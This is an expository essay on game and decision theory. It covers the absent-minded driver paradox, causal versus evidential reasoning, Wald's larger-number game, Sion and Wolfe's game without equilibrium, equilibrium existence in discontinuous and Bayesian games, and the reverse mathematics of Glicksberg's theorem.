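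Halpern suggested that the driver reconsiders his plan only on his first visit to the information set. He is then certain to be at the first exit, and re-optimizing gives 2/3 again. Piccione and Rubinstein found this hard to justify. If the driver can infer from his wish to change the plan that this is his first visit, they asked, why should he infer the same thing when he has no such wish? Halpern and Pass avoid the difficulty by assigning each exit the probability that the trip reaches it, which is 1 for the first exit and 2/3 for the second. These probabilities don't have to add up to 1, and the driver judges his plan from the point where a play first reaches the information set.

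### The answer to the critics

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) replied to all these papers, noting that most of their critics had arrived at 2/3 but from assumptions that contradict one another. Aumann, Hart and Perry have the driver plan at the bar, whereas Gilboa allows no planning. Halpern lets him revise everything, but only once. Pierpaolo Battigalli lets him change only his present action and his actions at information sets that the old plan would never reach. Barton Lipman also described a view on which the driver expects to follow his new plan at every later exit, which gives 4/9.

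They then offered a new version of the paradox. Suppose the driver carries a program that computes the rational plan, and runs it at every exit. Once it shows its answer, he can type Y to carry out that plan, or N to replace the program with one that continues with some other fixed probability from now on. A rational person should surely type Y whatever the alternative. But if the answer is to continue with probability 2/3 and the alternative is 1/3, he expects 1.6 from Y and 1.8 from N. Typing Y is best against every alternative only if the program's answer is 4/9, and they added that it is easy to invent another test that 4/9 fails.

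Piccione and Rubinstein had no doubt that a driver who can commit at the bar should commit to continuing with probability 2/3 at each exit. They concluded that decision theory can't settle what he should think afterwards, because the standard tree doesn't specify when he decides, whether he can revise his decision or how far ahead his control extends. These details don't matter with perfect recall. The gap in the tree is the strongest part of their case, since every critic had to add an assumption about these details to get a definite answer.

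### Causal and evidential reasoning

More recent papers describe the dispute in terms of causal and evidential decision theory, which philosophers also apply to other problems. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by its effects, and evidential decision theory evaluates it by what it is evidence for. Tewolde and colleagues define a way to test a plan under each theory. A causal reasoner who considers a different action assumes that she changes only her present choice. An evidential reasoner assumes that she makes the same change on every visit to the information set, including past ones. If no play meets an information set twice, the two tests agree.

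Aumann, Hart and Perry's test is causal. The calculation that led to 1/3 is neither causal nor evidential, because the driver changes his present choice and any later one but keeps the belief of 0.6, which assumes that he followed the old plan earlier.

The result also depends on how the driver forms his beliefs. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) pairs causal reasoning with a general form of thirding, and evidential reasoning with a general form of halving. The driver's problem shows why when we compare the probabilities of continuing under each combination.

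| | Counts every visit | Counts every trip once |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 2/3 | 0.74 |
| Evidential | 0.53 | 2/3 |

An evidential driver who counts visits maximizes (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), which gives double weight to trips that reach both exits, although each trip yields only one payoff. A causal driver who counts trips assigns a probability above 0.6 to being at the first exit, so he is too willing to continue.

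The two pairs that give 2/3 here are not equally strict. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed in 2022 that a lone player's optimal plan passes both tests, and that any plan that passes the evidential test also passes the causal one, but not the reverse. Tewolde and colleagues extend the result to games with several players. In their version of the driver's story, the driver gets 6 if he passes two exits and leaves at a third, and 0 otherwise. If he plans always to exit, he knows he is at the first exit. Continuing once would only make him leave at the next exit and still get 0, so his plan passes the causal test. But tossing a fair coin at every exit would give him an expected payoff of 6/8 = 0.75.

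The causal pairing has also been applied to Newcomb's problem. A chooser can take an opaque box alone or together with a clear box that holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she foresaw that he would take it alone. Causal reasoners usually take both boxes, because their choice can't change what is inside. Suppose, though, that the predictor works by simulating the chooser, who can't tell whether he is the real person or the simulation. If he thinks the two equally likely, taking only the opaque box is better by $499,500 on average, because it gains him $1,000,000 in one case and loses him $1,000 in the other. Like the driver, he makes one choice in two places that he can't tell apart. The wiki entry *Absent-Minded Driver Dilemma* notes that the driver's two choices are linked only by his poor memory, with no predictor involved.

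Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, extend this reasoning to predictors that don't simulate anyone. They show that the plan a person would choose in advance is compatible with causal reasoning if the prediction varies smoothly with the person's choice probabilities. If the prediction can jump, then in some cases no reasonable belief about one's location makes the two compatible.

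*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) constructs a set of bets that a Beauty who follows evidential decision theory would accept one by one, although together they are sure to lose her money. She could avoid the loss by assuming that her decision in a white room tells her nothing about what she decides in a black one. But that assumption looks unreasonable if the case includes a brain scan showing that the room's color doesn't influence her decisions.

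In his forum post, Wei Dai asks why the driver shouldn't remember the best plan from the bar, or work it out again at each exit, and follow it. The driver would then never need the probability that he is at the first exit. This approach always leads him to the best plan, but Dai concedes that it doesn't satisfactorily explain what the driver should believe. Halfers and thirders still disagree about that.

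## Naming the larger number: infinitely many strategies and no equilibrium

Nash's theorem covers only finite games. In 1945 Abraham Wald described a game with infinitely many strategies and no equilibrium. Two players each name a whole number, and whoever names the larger one wins 1 from the other. If the numbers are equal, nobody pays.

There is no equilibrium in pure strategies, because a player who loses or ties could have won by naming a larger number. There is none in mixed strategies either. Suppose one player names 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. The other player can name 11 and win with probability 1,023/1,024.

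The same reply works against any mixture. His probabilities add up to 1, so for any small ε there is a number N such that he names something below N with probability greater than 1 − ε. If she names N, her expected payoff is more than (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε. In an equilibrium her expected payoff must be at least this high for every ε, so it must be 1. By the same argument, his must be 1 too. The game is zero-sum, so their expected payoffs cannot both be 1, and there is no equilibrium.

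The game doesn't have even an approximate equilibrium. Whatever strategies the two players use, at least one has an expected payoff of 0 or less and could raise it to almost 1 by naming a large enough number. Nash's proof requires that every player always have a best reply, and that condition fails here. Against a player who names each number with half the probability of the one before, each larger number does better than the last, so none is best.

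In *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games*, Holzman (2023) considers the smaller games formed by deleting strategies from a game that one player wins and the other loses. Holzman shows that the minimax equation, with suprema and infima in place of maxima and minima, holds in all of them exactly when none is a copy of the larger-number game.

### Capping the numbers

If the players may name only the numbers from 1 to n, the game is finite. A player who names n never loses, so each player can guarantee a payoff of at least 0. If either player named a smaller number with positive probability, the other could get an expected payoff above 0 by naming n. Both players therefore name n in the only equilibrium.

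As n grows, this equilibrium does not converge to a mixed strategy. Each number has probability 0 once n exceeds it, so the limit would give every number probability 0, and these probabilities can't add up to 1.

We could stop the escape by adding a strategy called "infinity", which beats every number and ties with itself. Both players then name infinity.

### Glicksberg's theorem

In *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (1952), Irving Glicksberg proved the following theorem, which gives conditions that guarantee an equilibrium.

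*A game with finitely many players has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies if every player's set of pure strategies is compact and all payoffs are continuous.*

For sets such as an interval, compactness means that every sequence of strategies has a subsequence that converges to a strategy in the set. The interval from 0 to 1, including its endpoints, is compact, but the set of whole numbers is not, because the sequence 1, 2, 3, … has no convergent subsequence.

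Suppose a man and a woman each choose a position on a street one kilometer long. She pays him the square of the distance between them, so he wants to be far from her and she wants to be near him. In equilibrium she stands in the middle and he tosses a coin to choose between the two ends. He gets 1/4. She can't do better, because at position y she would pay (y² + (1 − y)²)/2 on average, which is smallest at y = 1/2. He can't do better either, because no point is farther from the middle than the ends.

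Now suppose they can stand only at points that divide the street into n equal parts. If n is odd, the middle is not available, and she tosses a coin to choose between the two points nearest to it. He still tosses a coin to choose between the ends, and his expected payoff is 1/4 + 1/(4n²). With three parts this is 5/18, or about 0.278. As n grows, her two points approach the middle and his payoff approaches 1/4, so the equilibria of the finite games converge to the equilibrium of the infinite one.

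This also works in general and gives one proof of the theorem.

1. Choose a finite grid of strategies for each player, so fine that moving to the nearest grid point never changes a payoff by more than ε.
2. By Nash's theorem, the game on the grid has an equilibrium. In the full game, nobody can gain more than ε by leaving it, since any strategy earns at most ε more than the nearest grid point.
3. Repeat this with smaller and smaller ε. Because the strategy sets are compact, some subsequence of the equilibria converges, in the sense that the average of every continuous function converges.
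4. Payoffs are continuous, so the expected payoffs converge too. In the limit nobody can gain anything by switching, so the limit is an equilibrium.

Glicksberg instead extended Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces. He covered the domain with finitely many small neighborhoods, applied the ordinary theorem to the finite-dimensional shape spanned by their centers, and obtained a point that almost belongs to the set the map assigns to it. As the neighborhoods shrink, these points cluster around a true fixed point. According to Park, Ky Fan published the same extension in the same year.

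### Sion and Wolfe's game on a square

Compact strategy sets do not guarantee an equilibrium when payoffs are discontinuous. Adding "infinity" to Wald's game makes the strategy sets compact, but if infinity loses to every number instead of beating it, no player wants to choose it and there is still no equilibrium. That rule looks contrived, but in 1957 Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe found an example with a natural interpretation.

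He chooses a number x from 0 to 1, and she chooses a number y from 0 to 1. She wins 1 from him if her number is larger than his by less than 1/2. If the numbers are equal, or hers is larger by exactly 1/2, nobody pays. Otherwise he wins 1 from her.

For example, two generals, a man and a woman, each divide one unit of troops between two battlefields. He sends x to the first and she sends y, and each sends the rest to the second, where she already has half a unit stationed. The larger force wins each battlefield. He gets 1 if he wins either battlefield and −1 if he loses both.

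He can guarantee 1/3 by choosing 0, 1/2 and 1 with equal probability. The table shows his payoffs.

| | y = 0 | 0 < y < 1/2 | y = 1/2 | 1/2 < y < 1 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| x = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

She can hold him to 3/7 by choosing 1/4 with probability 1/7, 1/2 with probability 2/7 and 1 with probability 4/7.

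| | x = 0 | 0 < x < 1/4 | x = 1/4 | 1/4 < x < 1/2 | x = 1/2 | 1/2 < x < 1 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 1/4 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y = 1/2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| y = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | 3/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 3/7 | 1/7 | −1/7 | 3/7 |

Neither can do better. Suppose she knows his mixture and plays 1/2 − δ with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. Every x then earns him at most 1/3, except those in the interval from 1/2 − δ up to, but not including, 1/2. The probability that his number falls in this interval goes to zero as δ does, so she can hold him as close to 1/3 as she likes. If instead he knows her mixture, he can play 0, 1/2 − δ and 1 with probabilities 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7. This earns him at least 3/7 against every y outside the same interval.

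In any equilibrium of a zero-sum game, the two players' guarantees are equal. Here they are 1/3 and 3/7, so the game has no equilibrium. The gap between them is 2/21, so whatever the players do, at least one of them can gain any amount below 1/21 by switching strategies.

The proof by finite games fails at its last step. In *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, Aspect and Ewerhart (2026) solved the game on grids that divide the interval into n equal parts. If n is even and at least 4, the value is 2/5. He chooses 0, the last grid point below 1/2, and 1 with probabilities 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, and she chooses the last grid point below 1/2, 1/2, and 1 with the same probabilities. As the grid gets finer, her first two points merge, so in the limit she chooses 1/2 with probability 2/5 and 1 with probability 3/5. He can then earn 3/5 by choosing 0, so the limit is not an equilibrium.

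With an odd number of parts, the value is 3/7. On these grids y can never equal x + 1/2, so Aspect and Ewerhart also tried small changes to the rule that bring such ties back. Depending on the change, the value is 2/5, 1/3 or 1/2, and 1/2 lies outside the range between the two guarantees. The value depends on which player can get closer to 1/2 from below. It is 1/3 if only he is confined to an even grid, and 3/7 if only she is.

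The failure also depends on the exact size of her head start. Aspect and Ewerhart show that the game has the value 1/2 if her head start is between 1/3 and 1/2, and the value 1/3 if it is between 1/2 and 1. In this range, the game has no value only when the head start is exactly 1/2. I think this makes the example less worrying in practice, though a value that jumps from 1/2 to 1/3 at that point is a poor basis for predictions.

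### Price competition and other games with jumps

Economists can't always assume that payoffs are continuous. Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost and sell it to a customer who will pay up to 1. The cheaper firm makes the sale, and if the prices are equal, each makes it half the time. When prices are tied, a firm that cuts its price by a cent goes from making the sale half the time to always making it, so payoffs jump at ties. Still, it is an equilibrium for both to charge 0.

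In 1986 Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin gave conditions that cover many such games. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, explain them by what can go wrong when we take a limit of finite games: the equilibrium payoffs may not survive the limit, and the payoff from a deviation may jump up there. Dasgupta and Maskin required, roughly, that

- payoffs jump only at exceptional combinations of strategies, such as ties;
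- the sum of the payoffs never jumps down in the limit;
- a player at a jump can do nearly as well by moving slightly to one side.

The two firms meet all three conditions. In particular, the sum of their payoffs is the lower of the two prices, which is continuous even at a tie.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Suppose that one firm has no costs and the other has a cost of 0.4. At a tie, the zero-cost firm loses half its sales to a firm that earns less from them, so the sum of their profits jumps down. This game still has a mixed equilibrium, although Khan and colleagues list price competition with unequal costs among the games that have only approximate equilibria, which is true of pure strategies. In the mixed equilibrium, the zero-cost firm charges 0.4 and the other firm picks a price uniformly at random between 0.4 and 0.6. The zero-cost firm always makes the sale and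 earns 0.4. If it charged 0.5, it would sell only half the time and earn 0.25. The other firm earns nothing, and could sell only by charging 0.4 or less, which brings no profit.

In 1999, Philip Reny used a direct fixed-point argument instead of limits of finite games. His main condition, better-reply security, follows from two simpler ones. The first, payoff security, means that each player can secure nearly her current payoff even if the others change their strategies slightly. The second, reciprocal upper semicontinuity, means that whenever one player's payoff jumps down in a limit, another's jumps up, which is always true in a zero-sum game. *Efficiency and Equilibria in Games of Optimal Derivative Design* (2011) states the theorem for pure strategies, which also requires compact strategy sets and quasiconcave payoffs. Quasiconcavity means roughly that a player's payoff has no two separate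 peaks as she varies her own strategy. *Capacity and Price Competition in Markets with Congestion Effects* (2019) studies firms whose profits are not quasiconcave, and uses a later theorem by McLennan, Monteiro and Tourky to prove that an equilibrium exists.

For mixed strategies, the game must be payoff secure when the players can mix, and payoff security in pure strategies doesn't guarantee this. Sion and Wolfe's game is payoff secure in pure strategies, but suppose she chooses 1/2 with probability 2/5 and 1 with probability 3/5, so that he can earn 3/5 by choosing 0. Whatever strategy he then uses, she can move her 1/2 down slightly, to a point that he is unlikely to be just above, and he can't expect much more than 2/5. Boudreau and Schwartz (2019), in *A Knife-Point Case for Sion and Wolfe's Game*, call such points hiding spots and trace the failure of several other known games to them.

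Another approach changes the payoffs at the jumps. Suppose customers are spread evenly along a street from 0 to 1 and go to the nearer of two shops. Shop 1 may locate anywhere from 0 to 0.8, and shop 2 anywhere from 0.8 to 1. Shop 2 always does best at 0.8. Shop 1 then gets more customers the closer it is to 0.8, approaching 80 percent, but at 0.8 itself the shops split the customers equally. Shop 1 therefore has no best reply, and there is no equilibrium. Leo Simon and William Zame proposed in 1990 to let the theory determine how ties are split. If shop 1 gets 80 percent of the customers at a tie, both shops locate at 0.8 in equilibrium. Khan and colleagues object that the rule for ties is often part of the situation, as in an auction, so changing it means analyzing a different game.

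### Numbers larger than any number

Khan and colleagues instead change the definition of a mixed strategy. Ordinary probabilities are countably additive, meaning that the probabilities of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. If we require this only for finitely many events, a player in Wald's game can give probability 0 to every number and still name some number with probability 1. Her number is then almost surely larger than any number we specify in advance. Khan and colleagues prove that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium in these finitely additive strategies, even if it has infinitely many players.

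In Wald's game, if both players use strategies of this type, neither gains by naming a particular number, because that number would lose for certain. But the two strategies don't determine the expected payoff, which can be anything from −1 to 1, and each value gives an equilibrium. *Solution of Wald's game using loadings and allowed strategies* (2011) describes an earlier version of the problem, in which the value depends on the order in which we average over the two players' choices.

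Khan and colleagues therefore prefer equilibria that are limits of finite games. In Wald's game, these have payoffs of 1, 0 or −1, and the player whose finite list contains the larger number wins. In Sion and Wolfe's game, he gets 2/5 if both players can come equally close to 1/2, and 1/3 if she can come closer. Khan and colleagues conclude that an infinite game isn't fully specified until we know which large finite games it stands for. Aspect and Ewerhart don't regard this or the other modifications as solutions to the original game. I agree with them about Wald's game, since nobody could carry out a strategy that gives every number probability 0.

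### Infinitely many types

In a Bayesian game, which Harsanyi introduced in 1967, each player has private information, called her type, and beliefs about the other players' types. In Kuhn's poker, for example, a player's type is her card. If there are finitely many players, types and actions, Nash's theorem gives an equilibrium. With infinitely many types there may be no equilibrium, even if each player has only two actions.

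A strategy must now be measurable, which means regular enough for its expected payoff to be defined. In 2003, Robert Simon published the first Bayesian game without a measurable equilibrium, which had three players. Hellman (2012), in *A Game with No Bayesian Approximate Equilibria*, built on an example by Yehuda Levy to find a two-player game without even an approximate measurable equilibrium.

It is easiest to picture Hellman's game as an endless row of people, with a fair coin tossed for each. Everyone sees her own toss and the tosses of all the people after her, but none of the earlier ones. Each person chooses U or D, and her payoff depends on her own toss and the next person's choice. (Hellman's two players decide for alternate positions in the row.)

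| Her toss | If she chooses U | If she chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 if the next person chooses U, otherwise 0 | 0.3 |
| Tails | 0.7 | 1 if the next person chooses U, otherwise 0 |

If the next person's choice is certain, the best reply after heads is to copy it, and the best reply after tails is to do the opposite.

First, almost nobody mixes in equilibrium. A person mixes only if the next one chooses U with probability exactly 0.3 (after heads) or exactly 0.7 (after tails). So a person mixes only if the next one does, and then after at most one of the two tosses. The probability that a given person mixes is therefore at most half the probability that the next person does, at most a quarter of the probability for the person after that, and so on, so it is zero.

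The first person's choice then depends, through a series of copies and reversals, on choices further and further down the row. If her strategy is measurable, we can predict her choice from the first *k* tosses with as small a chance of error as we like, provided *k* is large enough. But toss *k* + 1 also determines whether her choice is reversed, and nobody further down the row sees that toss. Given the first *k* tosses, she is therefore equally likely to choose U and D, however large *k* is. This contradicts the prediction, so no measurable equilibrium exists. Hellman proved the stronger result that some type can always gain more than ε by switching, for any ε below 1/100, and that this remains true after small changes in the payoffs.

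The game does have equilibria that are not measurable. For any one sequence of tosses, we can fix one person's choice arbitrarily and work out everyone else's from it. But doing this for all sequences at once gives strategies so irregular that expected payoffs at the start of the game are undefined.

Hellman's result requires every type to be within ε of her best reply. Simon and Tomkowicz (2017), in *A Bayesian Game without ε-equilibria*, required this only on average over a player's types, and found a three-player game with no measurable equilibrium even under this weaker condition, for any ε up to 1/1000. *A Continuous Paradoxical Colouring Rule Using Group Action* (2021) reports a later game by Simon and Tomkowicz in which approximate equilibria don't exist even for strategies measured with finitely additive probabilities, as long as those probabilities agree with the usual ones and with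 the players' beliefs.

*Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) shows that equilibria exist when players' beliefs are absolutely continuous, even if those beliefs don't come from a shared prior. Roughly, this means that a player's beliefs can't give positive probability to an event that would have probability zero if the types were independent. Hellman's game violates this condition because each person knows exactly what the next one sees.

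### Which axioms Glicksberg's theorem needs

Reverse mathematics is a branch of logic that studies which axioms a theorem requires. It starts from a weak system called RCA₀, in which, roughly, we can construct only what a computer could compute. Adding weak König's lemma gives the stronger system WKL₀. The lemma states that every infinite tree whose nodes are finite strings of zeros and ones has an infinite path. In the still stronger system ACA₀, we can prove that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence.

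In 2023 NingNing Peng, Weiguang Peng and Takeshi Yamazaki proved Glicksberg's theorem for compact metric spaces, such as intervals, in ACA₀. They took a convergent subsequence of equilibria of finite games, as in the four steps above. They also asked whether the theorem needs ACA₀. Peng and Peng (2026), in *The Reverse Mathematics of Mixed Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games*, proved that it does not, because the theorem is equivalent to weak König's lemma over RCA₀.

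They write the definition of an equilibrium as an infinite list of conditions on a combination of strategies. For any finite set of these conditions, an equilibrium of a suitable finite game satisfies them all. By compactness, some combination then satisfies the whole list. The proof does not use convergent subsequences.

The other direction needs only one player. Take an infinite tree of the kind in the lemma, and let the player choose an infinite sequence of zeros and ones. For each *m* she loses 2⁻ᵐ if the first *m* digits of her sequence are not in the tree. She can make her loss as small as she likes by following the tree for long enough, but it is zero only if her sequence is an infinite path. A best strategy must therefore have zero loss, so it gives a path. If the strategy is mixed, we can find a path by choosing each digit so that the digits so far have positive probability.

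A computer can generate some infinite trees that have no computable infinite path. The corresponding one-player games have computable payoffs and an equilibrium, but no computable equilibrium. Peng and Peng also show that the theorem remains equivalent to the lemma for symmetric zero-sum games on the unit square with very smooth payoffs, given by power series with rational coefficients. However, RCA₀ already proves that approximate equilibria exist, and a computer can find one for any ε by searching through mixtures with rational probabilities.
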